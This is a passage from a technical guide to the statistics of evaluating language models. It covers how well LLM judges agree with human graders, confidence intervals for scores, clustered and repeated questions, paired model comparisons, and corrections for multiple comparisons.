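Both tests make it harder for the judge to pass when there is more uncertainty. In the clinical reasoning benchmark described above, however, the judge is acceptable if the 95% confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average. A smaller sample can therefore make it easier to pass, because it gives a wider interval.

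Neither test would reliably catch the problem in the running example, because both average over all the answers and a judge that grades B more leniently could still pass. To catch it, the evaluator would have to recruit a third human grader and run the test on each model's answers separately.

### Published validations

How well a judge agrees with human graders varies widely with the task. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) measured whether 16 models refuse requests to help with research misconduct. Three people marked a sample of 1,000 responses, and the judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with each other. A refusal is usually easy to recognise. The criteria in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, are mostly factual, such as whether a calculated value is within a stated tolerance. People agreed with each other almost perfectly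 on these criteria, and the judge agreed with them nearly as well.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Experts compared models' work with that of a human professional, and OpenAI built a grader from GPT-5 to imitate the experts' judgments. HealthBench, also from OpenAI, uses a judge to decide whether answers to health questions meet criteria written by physicians.

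| Judge and task | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, refusals | Cohen's kappa | 0.857 | 0.852 to 0.894 |
| Automated rater, professional tasks with factual criteria | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4.1, HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.709 | 0.57 to 0.73, by theme |
| Gemma 4 31B, HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| GPT-5 grader, GDPval | Agreement with half credit | 65.7% | 70.8% |

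The GDPval figures indicate less agreement than they seem to. Each comparison is a win, a loss or a tie, and the measure gives half credit when only one of the two graders calls a tie. A grader that called everything a tie would therefore score at least 50%. Neither the automated grader's agreement with experts nor the experts' agreement with each other is far above that. This shows how hard the work is to rank, even for experts who spent more than an hour on the average comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

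The grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models than on work by other companies' models. One possible reason is self-preference. Another is that good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, which also lowered agreement between experts. Either way, agreement varies by model around the 65.7% average, so the grader could misjudge the gap between two models.

HealthBench's measure, macro-F1, needs some explanation. For each mark (criterion met or not met), F1 is

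$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of times the judge correctly gave that mark, $FP$ the number of times it gave it wrongly, and $FN$ the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that it is less sensitive than raw agreement to unbalanced labels. For A and B together, the judge's macro-F1 is 0.86, and a judge that passed everything would get 0.41, despite agreeing with people 69% of the time.

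*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mainly reflects disagreement between physicians, which occurs in about 22.5% of cases, rather than a weakness of the judge. The human figures in the table make this plausible. But a judge could get the same average whether it only sided with a minority of physicians on hard cases or also made mistakes on easy ones. Reporting its accuracy separately for the cases where physicians agree would help show which is happening.

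Two judges can agree with human graders about equally well and still give different scores. Gemma's macro-F1 on HealthBench is close to GPT-4.1's, but *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma is more lenient on criteria written for a specific conversation. The difference varies with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant can't remove it. Two models' scores are therefore not comparable if different judges graded them, even if both judges passed the same check against human graders.

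Many evaluations do much less checking than this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies that used a language model as a judge in medicine. Thirteen had no human experts check the judge, and the rest used a median of three. Three experts can be enough if they mark plenty of answers. The review also found that 36 of the 49 studies reported no bias testing, and only three tested for position bias.

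## Putting an interval around one model's score

The judge passed 216 of B's 300 answers. If we assume for now that every mark is right and no question leaked, only sampling error remains. With only one set of questions, the evaluator has to estimate the error's likely size from the marks.

### The percentile bootstrap on B's marks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data at random, with replacement, many times. For B it works as follows.

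1. List the 300 marks, with 1 for each of the 216 passes and 0 for each of the 84 fails.
2. Draw one mark at random, write it down and put it back. Do this 300 times. Some questions will come up twice or more, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Calculate the share of passes in the new set. It might be 209 out of 300, or 69.7%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 such scores.
5. Sort them. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

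This gives an interval of about 67.0% to 77.0%. With pass/fail marks, the interval can also be calculated without redrawing. Each draw has a 72% chance of being a pass, so the number of passes in a redrawn set follows a binomial distribution, whose middle 95% runs from 201 to 231 passes.

More draws make the result more repeatable. With 1,000 draws, the lower end could land anywhere from 199 to 202 passes. With 10,000 it will be 200 or 201, and with millions it settles on 201. But more draws don't add information, because every draw comes from the same 300 marks, so the interval stays ten points wide.

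### The normal and Wilson intervals

Two formulas do the same job without any drawing. The normal interval, also known as the Wald interval, is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed score and $n$ is the number of questions. For B, the square root (the standard error) is 2.6 points, so the interval is 72% plus or minus 5.1 points.

The weakness of this formula is that it estimates the spread from the observed score. A lucky sample with very few fails therefore looks more precise than it is. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering each possible true accuracy in turn, working out the spread that accuracy would produce, and keeping the accuracies for which the observed score would not be surprising. With $z = 1.96$, the result is

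$$\frac{n\hat p + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

Since $z^2$ is about 4, the centre is roughly the score B would have had with two extra passes and two extra fails. The Agresti–Coull interval is the normal formula applied to the data with those four results added.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believed about the accuracy before seeing any marks. If the prior makes every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, the updated distribution for B is a beta distribution with parameters 217 (the passes plus one) and 85 (the fails plus one), and the interval is its middle 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) includes a few lines of Python for this interval and the Wilson interval.

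The table gives the intervals from the four methods for B's score, for the judge's specificity on A's answers (of the 32 answers that people marked wrong, the judge marked 28 wrong), and for a model that gets everything right.

| Method | 216 of 300 | 28 of 32 | 300 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.9% to 77.1% | 76.0% to 99.0% | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 67.0% to 77.0% | 75.0% to 96.9% | 100% to 100% |
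| Wilson | 66.7% to 76.8% | 71.9% to 95.0% | 98.7% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 66.7% to 76.8% | 71.8% to 94.9% | 98.8% to 99.99% |

For B's score, the choice of interval hardly matters, since the ends differ by no more than 0.3 points. It matters much more for small subsets such as the 32 wrong answers and for scores close to 0% or 100%. For a perfect score, the normal interval has zero width, which implies an accuracy of exactly 100%, but a perfect score on 300 questions is only good evidence of an accuracy above 98%. The normal interval can also extend past 100%, as it does for 298 passes out of 300, where its upper end is 100.3%.

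A's Wilson interval is 60.5% to 71.1%, which overlaps with B's. This overlap doesn't mean the two models are equally good, because comparing separate intervals doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions.

The formulas also help in choosing the number of questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports that at a true rate of 70%, a 95% Agresti–Coull interval of plus or minus 5 points requires 320 cases, and one of plus or minus 2.5 points requires 1,288. At a true rate of 95%, the same widths require 93 and 314 cases.

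### When the bootstrap is worth using

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, and B's row of results supports that. The bootstrap is more useful for measures that have no simple formula for the interval, such as the macro-F1 scores that some validations of judges report.

One of two common ways to improve the percentile bootstrap is the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap. It also takes two values from the sorted list of redrawn scores, but it may shift them from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, depending on how many redrawn scores fall below the original score and how lopsided the data are. It measures lopsidedness by leaving out one question at a time. If every mark is a pass, every redrawn set is identical, so no choice of percentiles can help.

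Anglin proposes a simpler fix, adding one artificial pass and one artificial fail to the data before resampling. For F1, the additions are one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. In simulations where 10% of the items were positive, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals for F1 often fell short of 95% coverage even with 100 to 300 items, while the adjusted version almost always reached it. The same adjustment might work for Cohen's kappa, but Anglin didn't test that.

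### Coverage in published simulations

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true accuracy, by simulating evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and true accuracies drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval was also below 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% even with few questions.

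This test was too easy for the Bayesian interval, which assumed that all accuracies were equally likely. The simulation drew accuracies in exactly that way, so the interval's average coverage had to be right. But the team also tried other distributions of accuracy, and the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the normal one.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test with 12 fixed pass rates between 2% and 98%. A second test drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score.

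| Questions | Bootstrap, simulated | Bootstrap, real | Wilson, simulated | Wilson, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 85.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap's coverage was low largely because seven of the chosen pass rates were at most 10% or at least 90%. If a model passes 98% of questions, 74% of samples of 15 questions will contain no fail, and the bootstrap interval for each of those samples is 100% to 100%. BCa was not much better on the simulated data, where its coverage rose from 67.8% at 15 questions to 92.9% at 100. A Bayesian interval had average coverage between 94% and 97% at each sample size, although its coverage was only 81% in the worst single setting.

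Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 questions, and the evidence supports this advice for pass/fail marks. But neither study reports coverage for 200 to 500 questions, where many evaluations fall. Anglin's simulations go up to 250 cases and find that the percentile bootstrap rarely reaches 95% coverage when the true rate is 95%. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) reports coverage of 93.8% for the percentile bootstrap and 94.9% for BCa at 200 examples, but its data were skewed continuous scores, which behave differently from pass/fail marks.

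### Exact coverage with 300 questions

For pass/fail marks, the evaluator can fill this gap without simulation. A model can make any whole number of mistakes from 0 to 300, and each number gives one interval. The evaluator can work out which intervals contain the true accuracy and add up the probabilities of getting them.

Take a model with a true accuracy of 98.8%, which makes 3.6 mistakes on 300 questions on average. The probability of exactly $k$ mistakes is

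$$P(k) = \binom{300}{k}\,0.012^{k}\,0.988^{300-k}$$

This gives a 2.7% chance of no mistakes and a 9.7% chance of one. With no mistakes, every set redrawn for the bootstrap scores 100%. With one mistake, each draw has a 1 in 300 chance of picking it. A redrawn set then has more than two mistakes 8.0% of the time and more than three 1.9% of the time, so the 2.5% cut-off falls at three mistakes, or a score of 99.0%. Neither bootstrap interval contains the model's true score.

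| Mistakes in the sample | Bootstrap interval | Contains 98.8%? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% to 100% | No | 2.7% |
| 1 | 99.0% to 100% | No | 9.7% |
| 2 to 8 | From 98.3% to 100% (2 mistakes) down to 95.3% to 99.0% (8) | Yes | 86.5% |
| 9 or more | 95.0% to 98.7% or lower | No | 1.1% |

The supposedly 95% interval therefore contains the model's true score only 86.5% of the time. Almost all the misses come from lucky samples, which have so few mistakes that the interval is too short and too high. Adding one artificial pass and one artificial fail, as Anglin suggests, raises the coverage to 94.3%.

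The same calculation for other accuracies and methods gives these results.

| True accuracy | Normal | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| 90.5% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 98.5% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| 98.8% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| 99.5% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 93.5% |

Coverage jumps whenever the true accuracy crosses the end of one of the possible intervals. For example, the bootstrap interval for one mistake starts at exactly 99.0%. Total coverage is about 95% when the true accuracy is 99.0%, which that interval just includes, but drops to 80% at 98.99%, which it misses. A simulation that tests only round numbers can therefore make a method look better than it is.

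When accuracy is close to 100%, coverage depends mainly on the expected number of mistakes and very little on the number of questions. The drop to about 86% at 3.6 expected mistakes also occurs at an accuracy of 98.2% with 200 questions and at about 99.3% with 500. So even 500 questions may be too few for the bootstrap. The same calculation applies to rates close to 0%, such as how often a model gives a dangerous answer, with passes and fails swapped.

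For a score like B's, all three methods are fine at this size. Wilson is still the best default, because it takes no more effort and the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a score is too close to 100%.

### Questions that come in groups

These calculations treat the 300 questions as independent. If several questions share a passage or a template, a model that misreads the passage may fail all of them, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The formula for independent questions then gives an interval that is too narrow.

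How much too narrow depends on the size of the groups and on how similar the marks are within them. For groups of equal size $m$, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the marks of two questions in the same group. The effective number of questions is the actual number divided by this factor.

In Miller's results from Anthropic's models, allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, two reading tests with several questions per passage. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times as large. Squaring 1.88 gives a design effect of 3.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem.

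Suppose the correlation within B's templates is 0.3. Anglin's version of the Wilson interval uses the effective number of questions and reduces it a little further when there are few groups, because a few groups give a poor estimate of how much groups vary. B's 72% would then have these intervals:

| Where the 300 questions come from | Effective number | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated questions | 300 | 66.7% to 76.8% |
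| 100 templates, 3 questions each | 183 | 65.1% to 78.0% |
| 10 templates, 30 questions each | 23 | 51.7% to 86.1% |

With only ten templates, the score is almost useless as an estimate of how B would do on new templates. Writing more questions from the same ten would hardly help.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the correlation and has to estimate it from the marks. Miller's clustered standard error does this implicitly:

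$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the mark on question $i$, $\bar s$ is the overall score and $c$ runs over the groups. The formula adds up the deviations $s_i - \bar s$ within each group, then squares each sum. If B does unusually well or badly throughout a group, the deviations in that group don't cancel, and the standard error grows.

The equivalent bootstrap resamples whole groups. With 100 templates, the evaluator draws 100 with replacement, takes all the questions from each, calculates the share of passes and repeats. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the questions within each drawn template.

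Anglin compared these methods on simulated texts by 5 to 50 people, with a true rate of 90% and a within-person correlation of about 0.11. When each person contributed about 30 texts, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. This fits the design effect of 4.2, which implies that the interval should have been about twice as wide. Resampling whole people never reached 95% coverage, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, adding an artificial person with one pass and one fail gave 91.7% coverage, and also resampling the texts within each person gave 94.7%. The adjusted Agresti–Coull interval also reached 94.7%.

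When each person contributed only about three texts, the hierarchical bootstrap gave wider intervals than necessary. This is probably because resampling people with all their texts already captures some of the variation between those texts, and resampling the texts within each person counts it again. For B's 100 templates with three questions each, it should therefore be enough to resample templates and keep each one's questions together.

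Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's clustered interval contains the true score less often than it should on small tests. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage in their simulation, but they again generated the data from that model's assumptions. Anglin's adjusted intervals are easier to calculate and did well in a simulation that wasn't built around them, although the simulation used only one true rate and one correlation.

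All these methods need the same source labels as splitting the data by group. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

### Several answers to each question

If B answers each of the 300 questions five times, the evaluator has 1,500 marks but still only 300 questions. Putting 1,500 into the normal formula gives an interval of plus or minus 2.3 points, which is too narrow because the five answers to each question form a group and are not independent.

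Miller's remedy is to average the marks for each question, then calculate the standard error from the 300 averages. In the bootstrap, the evaluator draws questions and keeps all five marks for each one drawn.

How much the extra answers help depends on how much B's answers vary. In Miller's example, two thirds of the variance comes from chance in the answers and one third from the choice of questions. With $K$ answers per question, the variance is then

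$$\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}$$

of what it is with one. If this applied to B, the margin would shrink from 5.1 points to 3.5 with five answers, and it could never fall below 2.9. The pooled calculation's 2.3 points would be narrower than even unlimited answers could justify. If B gave equally good answers every time, the extra four would add nothing and the correct margin would still be 5.1.

Setting the temperature to 0 so that B always gives the same answer doesn't solve the problem. Miller warns that this changes the behaviour being measured and can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. A model that is normally right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another might, at temperature 0, always pass the first and always fail the second.

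In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed that a 95% confidence interval can miss the true score far more than 5% of the time if the evaluator resamples the wrong thing. Their benchmark tests AI agents on 15 simulated mobile apps. Each app has a set of tasks, each task has many configurations with different data and starting screens, and the agent attempts each configuration several times. In a simulation based on the results, resampling only the repeated attempts gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the tasks raised it to 95%.

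Repeated attempts added little information because they nearly always had the same result. The agents failed every attempt on about 68% of configurations and passed every attempt on about 32%. This also makes the normal interval unreliable for a single configuration. With three attempts, it usually has zero width, and its coverage was 25%, compared with close to 95% for Wilson's interval.

D'Oro and colleagues chose their 15 apps deliberately, so they treat them as fixed and never redraw them in the bootstrap. Their interval therefore applies to new tasks in those apps, but not to other apps. An evaluator also has to decide whether to treat templates or subject areas as fixed. If the conclusion is meant to hold for new ones, the bootstrap has to redraw them.

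### Errors that redrawing can't find

Like the formulas, the bootstrap doesn't account for judge errors or leaked questions. If the judge passed a wrong answer from B, that answer counts as a pass each time the bootstrap draws it, and leaked questions stay in the data even if the evaluator draws whole templates. The redrawn scores therefore vary around 72%, even if B's true accuracy is far from that.

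## Comparing two models on the same questions

If the judge's marks are right, two equally good models would show a gap as large as B's six-point lead over A only about 2% of the time. Many readers would still conclude that the lead could easily be chance, because the 95% intervals for A and B overlap.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the lead exceeds both margins added together. With margins of 5.4 points for A and 5.1 for B, B would need a lead of about 10.4 points. This is too strict, because A is unlikely to be very unlucky in the same evaluation in which B is very lucky. If the models had answered separate random sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

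$$SE_{B-A} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{2.73^2 + 2.59^2} \approx 3.8 \text{ points}$$

which gives an interval of −1.4 to 13.4 points.

A and B answered the same 300 questions, though. If the draw happened to include many hard questions, both scores fell and the difference between them hardly changed. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's mark from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. For B minus A, the difference is 1 on the 39 questions that only B passed, −1 on the 21 that only A passed, and 0 on the other 240. With $b = 39$, $c = 21$ and $n = 300$, the paired standard error is

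$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right)} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}$$

| Method | Lead needed | Interval for B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals must not overlap | 10.4 points | – |
| Difference between independent samples | 7.4 points | −1.4 to 13.4 points |
| Difference paired by question | 5.0 points | 1.0 to 11.0 points |

Getting the same precision from separate samples would take about 650 questions per model. Pairing helps only because the models tend to do badly on the same questions. The correlation between their marks is 0.54, which reduces the variance of the difference by about 54%.

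Published results often don't use this precision. Wang (2025) writes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that Meta's report on Llama 3 gave separate intervals of around 7 points for models on HumanEval's 164 questions. Readers can't do the paired calculation from those intervals alone, because it needs the marks on each question.

The uncertainty in a comparison depends on which two models are being compared, so a better error bar around each model doesn't solve the problem. Two versions of B might get different marks on only 5% of the questions, which gives a margin of error of 2.5 points, while A and B differ on 20% and have a margin of 5. Evaluators should publish the question-by-question marks, or at least a table of the differences between models with their intervals.

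### The paired bootstrap, McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval

The paired bootstrap redraws questions and keeps both models' marks for each one. For A and B, it gives an interval of about 1.0 to 11.0 points, the same as the formula. A common mistake is to redraw A's and B's marks separately, which gives the wider interval for independent samples.

McNemar's test uses only the split questions, meaning those that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each split question would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test calculates how unusual a result of 39 to 21 would be in 60 tosses:

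$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{18}{\sqrt{60}} = 2.32$$

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.020. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 39 to 21, in either direction, and gives 0.027. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.020.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, the exact test raised a false alarm only 2.0% of the time on average, so it misses more real differences than necessary. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The simple formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. In one cancer study, 16 patients went into complete remission after an extra treatment and 6 went out of it, which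 gives a p-value of 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p, so only the mid-p result is significant at the 5% level.

A p-value doesn't show how large the lead is, so the evaluator also needs an interval. Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, proposed a small change to the paired formula. As *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* describes it, the method adds 1 to each of the two split counts and 2 to the number of questions:

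$$\frac{b-c}{n+2} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n+2}\left(\frac{b+c+2}{n+2} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n+2}\right)^2\right)}$$

The Bonett–Price interval for B's lead is 0.9 to 11.0 points, almost the same as before. The adjustment matters when the two models split on few questions. If A and B had received identical marks on all 300 questions, the bootstrap interval would have zero width, as it does for a perfect score, while the Bonett–Price interval would be −0.9 to 0.9 points.

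In simulations of paired pass/fail marks, Arawjo found that none of the five versions of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 questions. They covered the true difference between 85.6% and 91.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for Bonett–Price. But many of the simulated comparisons were extreme, with pass rates near 0 or 100%, or with one model passing almost all the questions that only one of the two passed. On samples of 100 from real benchmark results, the same bootstrap versions reached 94.5% to 96.9%.

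The ordinary bootstrap also rarely found a difference between equal models in the simulations, with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. Its misses therefore came mostly from comparisons where the models differed. A sample with no splits would produce such a miss, because the interval then contains only zero. A and B have 60 splits, far too many for this to happen, but it could easily happen with two models that both score 98%. Bonett–Price is the safer default and takes one line of arithmetic.

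Arawjo also tested Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method for paired marks. It did well on small samples but got worse beyond about 125 questions, so it's a poor choice for a set of 300.

### Planning the number of questions

The evaluator should decide how small a difference matters before running the models. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$. With one answer per question, it is

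$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference in marks on a question. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. For pass/fail marks, the variance is close to $s$, the share of questions on which the models split. The formula then becomes

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,s}{\delta^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{s}{n}}$$

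| Share of questions split | Detectable with 300 questions | Questions needed for 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (A and B if their marks were unrelated) | 10.6 points | 3,750 |
| 30% | 8.9 points | 2,620 |
| 20% (A and B) | 7.2 points | 1,740 |
| 10% | 5.1 points | 870 |
| 5% | 3.6 points | 440 |

Halving the share of splits halves the number of questions needed. Two versions of one model are therefore much easier to tell apart than two unrelated models with the same gap between their scores. Miller's example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap, fewer than the 1,740 for A and B, because it assumes a variance of 0.11 and no chance variation in the answers. Miller reasonably advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000 questions, but that may be too few with only one pass/fail answer per question.

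The evaluator has to estimate the share of splits in advance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. So the share of splits should be close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the models' accuracy. The formula gives about 21% for A and B, close to the actual 20%, and 9% for two models that score around 90%. Wang tested the rule only on evaluations of correctness and didn't account for related questions, so it's worth counting the splits in a small pilot too.

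With 300 questions, a true lead of six points would be significant only about 65% of the time. A true lead of three points would be significant about 21% of the time, and only when chance raised the measured lead to at least five points. Significant leads in small evaluations therefore tend to be larger than the true leads. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions. With 2,000 questions, the paired margin is two points if the models' results differ on 20% of them.

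A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good. If A and B had split 60 questions 30 to 30, the interval would still run from −5.1 to 5.1 points. To show that a cheaper model is good enough, the evaluator has to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that no part of the interval exceeds it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with limits fixed in advance.

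Evaluators should also fix the number of questions in advance. Checking the result after 100, 200 and 300 questions, and stopping as soon as it is significant, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 11%.

### More answers or more questions

Some splits occur only because the models' answers vary by chance. The evaluator can measure this by running model B twice and comparing the two runs as if they came from different models. The comparison should usually show no significant difference, and the share of splits shows how much B's answers vary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a test of this kind.

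Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation. Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50% on HumanEval would have to differ by the following amounts for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Method | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 11 points | 8 points |
| Many answers averaged | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing removes much of the variation between questions and averaging reduces the variation between answers to the same question. Wang found that chance variation in the answers is usually the larger source of noise in paired comparisons. If it made up two thirds of the variance in the comparison of A and B, averaging five answers per question would reduce the detectable difference from 7.2 points to 4.9. Collecting one answer to each of 1,500 different questions would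 take the same number of answers and reduce it to 3.2, so new questions are better if the evaluator can write that many. Averaged marks are fractions, so McNemar's test and the Bonett–Price interval no longer apply, but Miller's paired standard error still does.

Whether extra questions or extra answers to each question help more can depend on the subject. In a 2026 report on benchmark statistics, NIST analysed 22 language models using statistical mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A group of the language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether logical statements were valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task, so extra questions would help more on the first and extra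 answers more on the second. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they need more assumptions. A separate NIST guide to running benchmarks was still a draft when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026.

Related questions can make the paired interval too narrow, as they can for a single score. Pairing removes the effect of a template that is hard for both models, but not the effect of one that suits only B. If each of 100 templates supplied three of the 300 questions, and the differences within a template had a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the difference between the models would widen to −0.3 to 12.3 points. Miller's clustered formula corrects for this when applied to the differences instead of the marks.

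The interval also doesn't account for variation from choices such as the wording of the prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Solomon Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If B's standard error were 40% too small, the correct margin would be 8.4 points and the lead would no longer be significant.

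### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of model B on the 300 questions and reports the best score. Luck will inflate that score, as it does when someone picks the best of ten judge prompts. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. At B's level, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the winner would look about four points better than it is.

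Testing all the versions on the same questions makes this inflation smaller. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together, so it has no effect on which version wins. Only luck that differs between versions matters, and the average inflation becomes

$$1.54\sqrt{\frac{s}{2n}}$$

If each pair of versions gets different results on 20% of the questions, the winner's score is 2.8 points too high. The inflation falls to 2.0 points when they differ on 10% of the questions, and to 1.4 points at 5%. It is also smaller if one version is much better than the others, because its win then depends less on luck.

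An ordinary paired test doesn't protect against this. Ten versions make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and each pair splits on 20% of the questions, the best and worst would differ by 5.6 points on average, more than the five points needed for significance in a single comparison. At least one pair would appear significantly different about 63% of the time.

### Correcting for many comparisons

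The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each comparison, so that the chance of even one false alarm stays at 5%. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons $m$. Šidák's is slightly less strict and tests each comparison at

$$1 - 0.95^{1/m}$$

Adding a third model, C, to the evaluation of A and B makes three comparisons, and the Šidák correction sets the significance level for each at 1.7%. The Bonett–Price interval for B's lead widens to (−0.2, 12.1) points, which now includes zero, so the lead is no longer significant. With all 45 comparisons between ten versions and 20% splits, a difference would have to reach about 8.4 points to be significant.

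This can be too strict because the comparisons are logically linked, which Shaffer's procedure takes into account. If the evidence shows that A and C differ, B can't be equal to both. At most one of the two remaining comparisons can then be between equal models, so the evaluator can test both at 5%. If C is clearly worse than A, B's lead over A (p = 0.020) is therefore significant again.

The Romano–Wolf procedure uses the correlation between the models' marks. It redraws the questions many times, keeping all the models' marks on each question together, and finds how large the biggest difference would be by chance alone. Differences larger than this count as significant, and the procedure repeats the test on the remaining comparisons.

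Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for p-values with 30 or more questions, but prefers Shaffer's procedure if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five fails. For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends Šidák below 100 questions. At around 200 questions, a bootstrap method called max-T gets closer to the intended coverage.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

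Counting how many benchmarks each model wins is a poor substitute for computing paired intervals. In a made-up example from Miller, one model wins by about three points on each of two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 points on a third. It seems better by that count, but only its loss is statistically significant, because the third benchmark has 5,000 questions and the paired intervals for both wins include zero.

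The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison that could have become the headline result. If the evaluator planned from the start to compare only A and B, no correction is necessary. If the developer tried ten versions of B and mentions only the best, readers can't make the correction, so the report should state how many versions the developer tried.

### A final set opened once

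A correction for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms, but the winner's score is still too high on average. To get an unbiased score, the evaluator needs to test the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it.

1. Before testing any version, divide the questions at random into a development set and a final set, keeping related questions together.
2. Test all the versions on the development set and choose one.
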